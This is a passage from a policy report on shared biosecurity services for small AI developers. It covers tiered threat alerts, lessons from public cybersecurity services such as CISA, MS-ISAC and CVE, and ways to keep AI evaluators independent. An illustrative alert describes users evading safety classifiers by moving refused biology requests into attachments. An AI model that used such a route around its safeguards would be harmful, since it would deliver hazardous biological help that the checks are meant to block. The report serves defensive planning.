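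The provider first has to verify each recipient, because an attacker could pose as a start-up. It should confirm that the organisation exists and has a model in use or close to release, and confirm the names of the employees who will receive alerts. For a university team, an institutional email address and a published paper might be enough. Even with these checks, the provider should assume that some alerts will leak.

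Next, the provider removes customers' details and hazardous biological information from each report. Hersman's proposal would allow companies to submit suspicious patterns, high-risk prompts and findings about capabilities, but not identifiable user logs or trade secrets. The provider's biologists may need to see a dangerous prompt to judge it, but most recipients of the report will not need to.

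The provider then decides who may see which parts. Intelligence agencies do this with a "tear line", writing a less sensitive version below it that more people may read. Government information about biological threats would need the same treatment, since few start-ups employ anyone with a security clearance.

The alert should list what a small team needs to check, how long the check takes and what to do if the model fails it. If the test prompts are too dangerous to send, the provider can run them against the developer's model and report only the score.

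Finally, recipients report back on whether they found the problem and whether the repair worked. If 40 developers run a check and none finds anything, the provider can withdraw the alert. If half of them find the problem, the provider should warn everyone else more urgently.

### One alert at three levels

This invented alert concerns a classifier that doesn't read attachments.

| Level | Who sees it | Text |
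|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | "Some safety classifiers check what a user types but not what the user attaches. If your product accepts attachments, make sure your classifier reads them." |
| 2 | Any verified developer | "In March, three hosted models answered biology requests that users had moved into spreadsheets after a refusal. Run the 40 harmless test files supplied with this alert. Your classifier should flag the marker phrase in each one. If it misses any, convert attachments to text before checking them. Allow two hours, and send us your score by Friday." |
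| 3 | Named investigators at developers that failed the test | "Eleven accounts did this, most of them less than a day old. The enclosed note describes the order in which they acted. Search your logs for that order since 1 February. Call our biologist before you ban anyone who might be a researcher." |

No level includes the users' original requests. A ten-person firm could do everything in the second version without knowing any virology, because the test files use a harmless phrase in place of a dangerous question.

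### Competition law and export controls

Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other, because companies could use a safety forum to coordinate prices or agree to hold back products. The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements keep its members within the law, but Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. A start-up with no lawyer will want that guidance even more than the largest AI companies do.

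Hersman cites a 2014 statement by the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department as a precedent for well-designed sharing, and suggests that companies send anonymised data to a central body rather than to each other. That body should refuse information about prices, customers, release dates and training methods, and each recipient should decide alone how to respond. The invented alert, for instance, contains instructions for checking attachments, not a request that all developers stop accepting them, which would look more like an agreement between competitors.

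Competition law may also be a reason to share threat information more widely. If customers came to expect protection that firms could provide only with the information members share, excluded firms could complain that the arrangement kept them out of the market.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some legal protection when they share information about cyber threats. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says the administration's approach to AI risks relies heavily on the cooperation this law enables. But FDD (2026), another think tank, described short-term extensions of the law in February, and EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reported in November that it was again close to expiring. The law was also written for cyber threats, so companies can't assume that it protects a report about someone's questions on biological viruses.

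Export controls can also discourage sharing, because a company that passes on controlled weapons-related information can face civil or criminal penalties. Hersman argues that this often makes silence the safer choice. The provider can leave such details out of ordinary alerts, but Congress may need to change the law before companies will share them with the provider.

### Privacy, rivals and very small teams

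Sharing the names of suspicious users would help catch someone who moves to a start-up after a large company bans them, but it would also spread mistakes. Even the hypothetical classifier in the earlier example, which was far better than any free one, was wrong in more than 99% of its flags. If companies shared names based on such flags, a vaccine researcher wrongly flagged by one company could lose access to every model. Companies should therefore share patterns of behaviour by default, and identify a person only after a human investigation, with legal advice and a way for the person to appeal.

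Large companies may also dislike paying for investigations that help their competitors. The Forum warns that sharing becomes less valuable if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. The provider can reduce those fears by hiding which company reported a problem and by giving that company time to fix it before alerting others. Governments could promise not to punish companies for what they report voluntarily, as long as companies must still file the reports that the law requires.

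Large companies also benefit from sharing threat information with smaller developers. If a start-up's model helps someone cause an outbreak, the political reaction will probably affect the whole industry. Small developers can also share threat information in return, since an attacker may try a new method on them first.

Recipients may still be too small to respond. If the provider sent 20 alerts a week and each took two hours to assess, a ten-person firm would need one full-time employee for the task. One well-chosen alert a fortnight, at three hours each, would take 78 hours a year. Meserole's advice to favour signal over volume therefore matters even more for small firms than for the Forum's members.

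A laboratory that plans to release a model's weights needs threat warnings before it does, so the provider should ask for the planned release date and not share it with other developers.

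## What free public cybersecurity services show about shared provision

Governments have supplied free help against hackers for more than 20 years to organisations without their own security specialists, mostly towns, schools, hospitals and water companies. Since early 2025 several of these services have lost funding, staff or official support, so a biosecurity provider can learn from how they ended as well as how they worked.

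### CISA's scans and its advisers

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has offered two kinds of free help. In vulnerability scanning, software repeatedly probes an organisation's internet-facing computers and reports known flaws. In a staff-led assessment, a CISA adviser reviews the organisation's defences with its managers and recommends improvements.

CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals* reports that nearly 3,500 organisations enrolled in scanning before April 2022 got better, as a group, at fixing flaws that attackers already exploit and at keeping exploitable services off the internet. But CISA was tracking the effect of a set of security goals it had published, and every organisation in the group was already receiving scans. The figures therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from the scans, the goals or a general improvement in security.

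In September 2026 CISA stopped providing six kinds of staff-led assessment, including reviews of how well an organisation could cope with ransomware or a supplier's failure. Geller (2026), in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*, attributed the decision to concerns about workload. CADE's *CISA retires six cybersecurity assessment programmes for critical infrastructure* reports that CISA said it wanted to reduce duplication, and that the agency had lost about a third of its staff. CISA now directs operators to a questionnaire that they fill in themselves. A small operator may not know what to do with the answers, just as a start-up may not know what to do about a worrying benchmark score.

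Nobody outside CISA can say how much the cut matters, because there are no public data on how widely operators used the assessments, as a security company executive points out in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026). Healey argues in *CISA, Market Failures, and the End of Free Cyber Assessments* (2026) that the government must replace the assessments with something better.

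Scanning was not among the six services that CISA cut. The agency could still cut it later, because it plans to spend a year reviewing its capabilities, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (2026).

### MS-ISAC after the federal money ended

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) passes warnings between American state and local governments, so if a new kind of attack hits one county, the others get an alert. The nonprofit Center for Internet Security (CIS) runs it, with federal support that began in 2005. Members also got free access to a security operations centre, whose staff watch for attacks, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026).

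In March 2025 CISA cut $10 million, about half of MS-ISAC's budget, and the rest of the federal money ended that September. CISA (2025) called this the "planned end" of its agreement with CIS and pointed local governments to grants and to its own free tools. CIS kept the service free for some months at a cost of about $1 million a month, then began charging for membership.

Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding and thousands* (2026) reports that MS-ISAC's membership fell from 18,574 to 5,618 by mid-June 2026, a loss of 70%. If $10 million was half the budget, the service had cost only about $20 million a year, or roughly $1,100 per member. But many states had already passed their budgets for the year when the fees began. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost access as a result.

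Some of the members who left could probably have paid. Kentucky reviewed its options and decided that membership wasn't worth the money. Charging a fee can help a provider learn which users value a service. NACo's *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026) reports that Carlos Kizzee, who runs strategy for MS-ISAC, told county officials that charging had helped it tailor its services. But a fee also excludes users who value the service and can't afford it. CIS gives free or discounted membership to only 254 of the 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million.

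Bulk purchase worked better. By June, 15 states had bought membership for all their local governments, and those purchases accounted for 2,895 members, more than half of the total. On average, each state's purchase kept 193 local bodies in the scheme. A university association or a cloud company that hosts models could make similar bulk purchases for AI developers.

Grants were a less reliable substitute. The Federal Emergency Management Agency at first barred local governments from spending federal cybersecurity grants on MS-ISAC's services. In July 2026 it let them buy individual services but not bundled memberships, because it couldn't judge whether a bundle's price was reasonable, according to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026). CIS's undated announcement, *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, reports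 that the grants can now cover membership too. GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026) described a bill to restore direct funding, but in November NACo still reported that the centre had lost all its federal money.

The evidence that MS-ISAC prevented harm is thin. CIS's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* reports that its network sensors detected 18% more incidents in 2025. The increase could reflect better sensors or more attacks, and it doesn't measure how many attacks the warnings stopped.

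CIS also says the quality of its threat information hasn't fallen. It has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because its three main data sources had shrunk only slightly by June. Some departing members had not yet been disconnected, and the rest presumably supplied little data. A biological alert scheme could likewise lose most of its small developers and still produce good alerts for the large companies that remained, because small developers see few harmful requests.

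### The CVE catalogue and its contract

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. Without these numbers, two scanners might describe the same flaw in different words, and a small IT team wouldn't know whether a single patch had fixed the problem both had reported. The nonprofit MITRE runs the programme under a contract with CISA. CISA counted 453 organisations that can assign numbers, so MITRE doesn't have to process every flaw itself.

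In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE program would lapse the next day. CISA extended it that night (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). The extension lasted 11 months, under a contract worth $57.8 million (CADE, *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months*). CISA later said the problem was contract administration, not a lack of funding. The distinction hardly matters to users, because a late signature could have stopped the service just as a budget cut would.

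Republican legislators had already pointed to this weakness in 2018, when they recommended replacing the programme's "piecemeal" short contracts with a dedicated budget line, Defense Daily reported. After the scare, some of the programme's board members set up a CVE Foundation, which aims to move the catalogue to a nonprofit with public and private funders, according to The Record. By March 2026 CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, Brumfield (2026) cited sources who believed the programme now had a protected line in CISA's budget.

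Congress may also write the programme into law through a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill, according to DiMolfetta's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026). Officials warned in August that rigid rules could make the programme harder to adapt, as DiMolfetta's *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) explains. A biological testing service would face the same problem. A statute that named a particular benchmark would protect that benchmark's funding long after it had stopped being useful for testing new models, so it would be better for the law to guarantee the service and let its staff choose the tests.

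Besides its money problems, the catalogue faces a surge in newly reported flaws. CISA published a plan in September to improve the quality of the entries. Starks (2026) reports in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that outside experts were sceptical, partly because CISA hadn't released the baseline figures they would need to judge any improvement.

### Britain's rule for closing a service

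Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) closed two free, automatic tools. Mail Check examined the settings that protect an organisation's email, and Web Check looked for weaknesses in its websites. Lack of money does not appear to have been the reason for either closure.

The NCSC's new policy, set out in *Introducing Active Cyber Defence 2*, commits it to supply only what the market can't, and to hand most successful new services to another part of government or a private company within three years. Firms already sold tools like Mail Check and Web Check, so the NCSC announced that it would retire both and spend the money on new projects, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Set to Retire Web Check and Mail Check Tools* (2025).

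The NCSC switched off Mail Check and Web Check on 31 March 2026. Powar (2026), in *Active Cyber Defence*, says that thousands of public bodies lost visibility into their email security overnight. Powar heads Red Sift, which sells email security products, so he has a reason to overstate the loss. Red Sift's *A guide to NCSC Mail Check and Web Check changes* notes that the NCSC's Early Warning and DNS Check services continue.

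The NCSC's rule is partly sensible, because a public body shouldn't spend money copying a product that its users can easily buy. But a product on the market may be too expensive for the organisations that most need it. LatchBio, for example, already sells biological audits and red-teaming to AI laboratories. Under a strict version of the rule, a public red-teaming service might have to close even if no ten-person laboratory could afford LatchBio's prices. Before a biosecurity provider withdraws a service, it should check whether small developers are buying the alternative.

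### Why some services lasted

Once CISA has built a scanner, scanning another organisation takes some computing and very little staff time. But each assessment takes an adviser's time, so assessments were an obvious thing to cut after the agency lost a third of its staff.

Another advantage of CVE was that people could use it without applying. Its numbers are built into the products that companies use to find and fix flaws. When the contract nearly lapsed, large security companies had as much to lose as small IT departments, and CISA acted within hours. MS-ISAC's smallest members had much less influence, and more than a year later the federal government still hadn't restored their funding. A public biological test set would therefore be easier to defend if large laboratories used it too, but they would then have more influence over it.

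A small team also needs results it can act on. A scan report identifies a particular flaw, which the team can often fix by installing a patch. An operator can learn from CISA's questionnaire that its planning is weak without learning how to improve it. For an AI developer, knowing that its classifier doesn't read attachments is much more useful than knowing that its model scored 58%.

None of this protects a service from a change in policy, as the NCSC's tools show, and a long history of funding doesn't either. MS-ISAC had received federal money for 20 years and lost all of it in about seven months. Public budgets usually run for a year, so many members that wanted to stay couldn't have found the money for membership fees in that time. A provider could avoid this problem by promising users a year's notice of any new charge.

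### Where biological misuse is different

MS-ISAC's low average cost depended on having more than 18,000 members. There may be only a few hundred smaller developers whose models need serious biological testing. Suppose maintaining a set of tests costs $2 million a year. That is $108 each for 18,574 users, but $10,000 each for 200 developers. Biological testing could still be worth the money, but a provider shouldn't promise funders a cost per user as low as a cybersecurity service's.

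A bigger difference is that a provider can't publish its biological test questions the way CVE publishes software flaws, because no patch can make hazardous knowledge harmless. CVE works because it tells everybody about a flaw. Attackers read the entries too, but defenders can install a patch, so openness usually helps defenders on balance.

A catalogue of weaknesses in biosecurity safeguards could still copy part of CVE's design. It could give each weakness a public number, a general description and a recommended repair, and keep the prompts and answers private. Approved testers could add entries, as 453 organisations do for CVE, so that one office didn't have to examine every report. But the repairs would only help models that somebody still controls, not downloaded copies of open-weight models.

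Less of the work can also be automated in biosecurity than in cybersecurity. A script can run BioTIER, SecureBio's test of what a model refuses, but it can't replace a virologist who notices that an apparently harmless answer solves a dangerous problem. Nobody has found a way to supply this kind of expertise cheaply in cybersecurity either. Axios' *CISA cuts risk exposing small businesses to cyber threats* (2025) notes that information-sharing centres send alerts but don't usually offer hands-on help such as penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a client's systems.

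The hardest difference to overcome is that the benefit of biosecurity safeguards is harder to measure. Suppose that 10% of 3,500 organisations suffer a serious cyberattack each year. A free service that halved the rate would cut the number of victims from about 350 to about 175, which a provider could notice within a year. Now suppose that the chance of a serious AI-assisted biological attack is 1% a year. Shared safeguards that halved it would raise the chance of a century without an attack from 37% to 61%, so even after 100 years without one, nobody could be confident that the safeguards had worked.

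The cybersecurity providers mostly failed to measure their benefits, even though they had plenty of attacks to count. They published numbers of members, sensors and detections, but hardly anything about CISA's assessments, so they had little evidence of benefit when somebody questioned the cost. A biosecurity provider will have to rely on intermediate results, such as whether developers fixed the problems that testers found, and it should start recording them in its first year.

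### Which AI safeguards resemble the successes

| Shared service for AI developers | Nearest cybersecurity service | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic retests with private questions | CISA's scanning | Well, but a bad score doesn't come with a patch |
| Alerts about new jailbreaks | MS-ISAC | Well for hosted models, poorly for downloaded weights |
| Numbered list of safeguard weaknesses | CVE | Partly, because the examples must stay private |
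| Hosted safety classifier | Tools that block connections to harmful websites | Partly, because harmful requests are harder to list than harmful websites |
| Written guidance | CISA's security goals and questionnaire | Well, including the need for help with interpretation |
| Filters for training data | None | Cheap to copy, but useful only before training |
| Expert red-teaming | CISA's staff-led assessments | Very well, and CISA ended those |
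| Laboratory trials | None | One trial can inform many developers, but each new one costs millions |

Automatic retesting is arguably the closest equivalent in AI biosecurity to a cybersecurity scanner. Running BioTIER's 542 prompts ten times each produces 5,420 answers. If answers average 1,000 tokens, a run costs between about $2 and $81 at the commercial prices quoted earlier. Weekly runs would cost roughly $80 to $4,200 a year for each model, plus the cost of judging the answers. At the top price, a provider could retest 200 models every week for about $850,000 a year.

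Expert red-teaming resembles the service that CISA dropped. That is a reason to protect it, since automatic tests will miss some of the most serious problems. The provider could use cheap retests to decide which developers need an expert, and fund the experts from a separate budget that it can't spend on retests, even when there are more models to retest. It should also publish how many developers the experts saw and how many problems those developers fixed, so that anyone proposing cuts can see what would be lost.

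## Paying for and governing the provider so that its tests stay independent

A protected budget for expert testers gives power to whoever controls it. Capture happens when a public or shared body is steered towards the interests of those it serves, tests or depends on. Even without taking a bribe or faking a result, a captured tester might pick an easier test, delay an awkward report until after a model's launch, or never build the test that a university team needs.

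Three groups are well placed to capture a biosecurity provider: the firms it tests, if they pay its fees; the largest AI companies, if they fund it as donors; and the government, if politicians direct its work. A rule that blocks one group's influence may not limit the influence of the others.

### Fees from the firms that want a test

An evaluator funded by fees has to keep winning contracts, so if companies can choose among several evaluators, each has a reason to be slightly more lenient than its rivals. People who commented on a report by NTIA (2024), an agency of the US Commerce Department, warned that auditors can become captured by the firms that hire them. The agency favoured more federal support for independent auditing and red-teaming.

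Larger clients can put more pressure on an evaluator. Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year, including $1 million from one large laboratory and $50,000 from a start-up. Losing the laboratory would cost it 20% of its income, and losing the start-up would cost it 1%. Small developers' fees are therefore less of a danger than large companies' fees. A provider that used large companies' fees to fund free tests for start-ups would be more exposed to pressure, because the free service would depend on keeping those companies happy.

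Companies can also withhold access. SecureBio could test GPT-6.2 Astra thoroughly only because OpenAI supplied an unreleased version without safeguards, and OpenAI could refuse next time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant such access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, so they know these contracts well, but their employers would gain from more auditing.

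SecureBio's record is mostly reassuring. Its income comes from public bodies in the United States and Europe as well as from companies, and its standard terms stop a developer from removing an unflattering result. In November it publicly reported the gap it had found in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals, even though OpenAI had already fixed the problem.

But SecureBio's terms can't make a company agree to a test. In its article on preparing for a "Bio Mythos" moment, SecureBio writes that companies often define the scope of testing themselves, and that nothing requires them to act on what auditors find.

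METR says it takes no money from frontier laboratories, which removes the pressure of fees. Even so, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives see the existing evaluators as too close to the top companies. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which investigated the incident, said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently moved to METR.

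None of this shows that METR softened a finding. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former frontier lab staff are well suited to judge models. The same is true of biology, where a provider that refused to hire anyone with past ties to a developer might struggle to find enough virologists.

The clearest sign that clients had captured an evaluator would be a gap between the results they pay for and the results independent testers get. If paying clients' models regularly scored ten points higher in the evaluator's reports than in independent runs of the same test on the same version, the evaluator would need to explain the difference. Another warning sign would be reports that always appear after a model's launch.

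### Money from the largest companies

Donors can steer a shared body without interfering with any particular result, by deciding which problems get money first and which developers it serves.

The Frontier Model Forum already does part of a public provider's job by publishing guidance, passing on warnings and paying for new tests. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its revenue, which comes from members' fees, as $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. The report lists six board members, one from each of the six companies in the information-sharing agreement. At least four of them worked in policy or public affairs, and none represented a smaller developer or the public. The Forum says it does not lobby.

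The Forum also controls the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pot for research and new tests funded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic donors. An outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first, and the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* called Meridian the "independent administrator". Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly ever since, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. An association run by large AI companies therefore now decides who gets the remaining money. A provider that relies on an outside administrator should name a replacement in advance.

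The grants don't suggest that the companies avoided uncomfortable questions. The fund paid for SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, whose 322 questions measure the kind of skill that a developer might prefer not to publicise. It also paid Nemesys Insights to write roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats.

The Frontier Model Forum chose 11 second-round projects from more than 100 proposals, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. None of the 11 project titles mentions smaller developers. This is weak evidence of neglect, because a small firm can use a test written for a large one, but the evidence would be stronger if the pattern continued for several more rounds.

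Three of the 11 grants went to FAR.AI, SecureBio and Nemesys, which also belong to the consortium preparing tests for the EU AI Office. The office could use those tests on models from the companies that endowed the fund. It should publish these connections next to its results, even though the grants were for other projects and a one-off research grant gives a donor much less influence than a yearly fee.

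The Forum says the fund has already allocated more than $10 million, so less than $2 million may be left. The fund could not support a permanent testing service even if the companies wanted it to.

ROOST, the nonprofit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox helped to set up, also has philanthropic donors. Its safety tools are open source, so anyone, including a rival, can inspect and change the code, and favouritism would be hard to hide there. Donors are more likely to influence what ROOST builds next. Companies that run games and chat services clearly need tools against child abuse and harassment, but have much less need for a screen that checks protein designs.

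There is a good case for accepting the companies' help. They see more attacks than anyone else and employ many of the people who know how to build classifiers. They also give away tools that help their rivals, such as OpenAI's classifier gpt-oss-safeguard, which a company intent on keeping start-ups out of the market would have little reason to do. A sceptic could answer that such gifts earn goodwill and set the standard that everyone else must follow. How well the companies maintain their free tools would help to settle the argument. OpenAI's free classifier missed most of the disguised hazards in LatchBio's test. If OpenAI improved its own filters and left the free one as it was, that would support the sceptic's view.

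### DualChem, a government test built by a company

Companies can also help to write the government's tests. Scale AI built DualChem, the chemistry benchmark it published in October, under a February 2025 research agreement with CAISSI. FedScoop reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject and Scale contributed its experience in building tests. Experts wrote 600 questions about work that could be used for good or harm, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. Scale ran the test on about 30 models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. Most models answered even when they recognised that a question could have harmful uses.

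Scale keeps the questions private. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, said the government has to be the one to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. This division of work is sensible, and it gave the government a test that it would have been slow to build alone.

It also has two weaknesses. First, Scale sells testing to companies and governments, and Fenkell told FedScoop it could easily build such tests "over and over again". An agency that buys every test from one supplier may find it hard to criticise or replace that supplier. Second, Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025, four months after the agreement began, so Scale holds a private test that the government may use on Meta's models.

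There appears to be no public evidence that Meta saw the questions or got better treatment. CAISSI could make the issue matter much less by keeping its own copy of the questions and having its own staff test Meta's models. The rules for a biological version of DualChem should require both steps from the start.

### Control by the government of the day

A government tester doesn't depend on fees or donations, but politicians can hire and fire its leaders, choose its targets and decide what it publishes. They might push it to be too lenient with a national champion, or too harsh with a company that has quarrelled with them.

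CAISSI is part of the US Commerce Department, which can also restrict models. According to SecureBio, the department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes this year to bar foreign nationals from its Fable model, after officials had informally raised doubts about the model's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide, and the department later lifted its restrictions. Before handing over a model without safeguards, a start-up might now reasonably ask who will see its test results.

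The reports about CAISSI's independence are fairly consistent with one another. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story from the news site The Information, says that at about the same time Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In June, Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) reported that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The director's replacement resigned after a few months. In October, Reuters described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where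 they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that, according to two former officials, the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The director of the centre's parent institute was filling in because the centre still had no permanent head, and Congress had begun asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its research. Critics told the Associated Press they feared the administration could alter or tone down findings, including those about bioweapons, to please the technology industry.

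Most of this comes from anonymous sources, and none of these accounts alleges that anyone changed a test result. The centre is also still publishing some work, since it released its draft on measuring uplift on 24 November. National security could justify some secrecy, because a detailed account of which biological tasks a model does well would help an attacker, but it doesn't justify withholding everything. UK AISI, also a government body, published new research on filtering biological training data in October.

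A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It could use the money, since it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that he has commissioned from his science advisers.

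The administration has been just as reluctant to publish its voluntary testing framework. Many details were still confidential in August (Tucker, 2026, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government then produced 132 pages of records, but these revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides reached an agreement in September. By early November, however, the administration was declining to produce key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

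A White House official told Curi that companies understand what the framework requires. If so, the largest developers know the standard but the public and most of their smaller rivals don't, which helps established firms whether or not anyone intended it.

Congress may give the centre a firmer legal basis. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. Authorisation only permits spending, so a later Congress could still provide less.

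A law would do more to keep the centre open than to keep it independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to stay neutral. One of them, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to remove the heads of independent agencies. Congress would therefore do better to give the centre specific duties, such as publishing results by a deadline, than to rely on its formal independence.

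Senator Maria Cantwell published principles in October under which both government and outside groups would test advanced models. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide suggested that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside testers could look for deception by AI agents. This division is reasonable, but outsiders would see the least of the biological tests.

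### What the remedies cost and what they block

In the table, "fees" means pressure from paying clients, "donors" means pressure from the large companies that fund a shared body, and "politics" means direction by the government in power.

| Remedy | Main cost | Fees | Donors | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal clearinghouse | A new office, plus industry fees | Mostly blocked | Partly | Barely |
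| AI Evaluator Forum's standards | Clients who refuse the terms | Partly | Barely | No |
| Independent verification organisations | Licensing and supervision | Only if developers can't choose | Partly | Partly |
| Compulsory pooled levy | A small charge on large developers | Blocked | Mostly blocked | No |
| Random assignment of testers | Some poor matches and lost time | Mostly blocked | No | Partly |
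| Board seats for small developers | A few days a month for each member | No | Partly | No |
| Publication deadlines | Biologists' time to remove hazards | Partly | Partly | Mostly blocked |

Companies that joined the clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would pay it fees, but they couldn't choose an auditor known to be lenient. Small developers would need an exemption from the fees. A company that expected a bad result could stay out, and voluntary income can disappear quickly, as MS-ISAC found when most of its members left. The clearinghouse would also be under direct government oversight. An administration could pressure one office more easily than a dozen private auditors, although it could still pressure the body that accredits those auditors.

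A compulsory levy, like the one that pays for New York's oversight office, prevents companies from opting out. If large developers had a combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a 0.02% levy would raise $20 million a year, enough for 100 engagements at the invented price of $200,000 used earlier. No company could threaten to stop paying, and the law could specify that payment brings no votes. But a levy needs legislation, and a hostile legislature could spend the proceeds on something else.

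Companies could start a voluntary version sooner. Under a plan in Tech Policy Press, an independent nonprofit would run a pooled fund and set criteria for assessors, such as a record in red-teaming and strong internal security. Putting a nonprofit in charge would ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. The plan's precedent is the AI Safety Fund under the Meridian Institute, an arrangement that ended in 2025.

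The best evidence for random assignment comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead assigned auditors to some factories at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and they knew that someone might recheck their readings. They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

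The experiment changed several things at once, so the improvement can't all be credited to the random draw. It is also much easier to recheck a chimney than a week of red-teaming. Biology also has few testers to draw from. If only three organisations can assess protein models, each will test the same developers every few years, and the draw will often pick an organisation that has to learn a developer's systems over one that already knows them. The provider could reduce this problem by drawing only among testers with the right expertise. Small developers would lose almost nothing, because they have no regular tester.

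Professional standards are cheaper. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in its AEF-1 standard. Brundage and colleagues want similar protections: compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. But a standard binds only the evaluators that adopt it, and a developer can hire one that hasn't. Cooling-off periods would also waste scarce expertise in biology. A virologist who used to work at OpenAI could be kept away from testing for two years, when the provider could just keep that person off OpenAI's models.

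Virginia is studying a scheme in which expert bodies called independent verification organisations would award seals of approval. If the state adopted it and let developers choose which body to pay, the bodies could end up competing to offer the easiest seal. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees company accountants, with the power to revoke a tester's accreditation.

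Board seats for small developers would help prevent the kind of capture in which nobody builds the tools they need. Board work of two days a month would take up about a tenth of a founder's working time, so the provider should pay for it. But small developers are also clients, and like large ones they would prefer easy tests and quick approvals. They should vote on which tools the provider builds and which clients it serves first, but have no say over test methods or results. A board of nine might have two members from small developers, two from large ones and five with no financial tie to any developer.

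Publication deadlines are the least expensive way to protect the provider from political control. The provider would register each test when it starts, unseal the entry when the model is released, and publish a summary within 60 days of the release. Its biologists would remove hazardous details, and the only other cuts allowed would be those that protect a developer's trade secrets. A minister could still suppress a summary, but everyone could see from the unsealed entry that it was missing.

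A provider could adopt several of these measures without waiting for Congress. It could draw testers at random, publish its donors and deadlines, and have a second team repeat a few engagements without seeing the first team's report. If it did 33 engagements a year, repeating three would add about 9% to the cost. Suppose the first teams had become so lenient that they overlooked a serious weakness in 30% of engagements, and that the second team always found it. Three repeats a year would then have a 66% chance of exposing at least one such miss in the first year and an 88% chance over two years. Honest testers also miss things, so a single miss should lead to questions about method before anyone alleges capture.

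## Keeping test material, models and findings secure as more developers take part

Random assignment, repeat testing and published summaries help keep a provider independent, but they also let more people see its tests and findings. Although sharing a biosecurity test more widely helps more developers, it can also reveal what is dangerous, let developers train models on the questions, and show attackers what a safeguard looks for.

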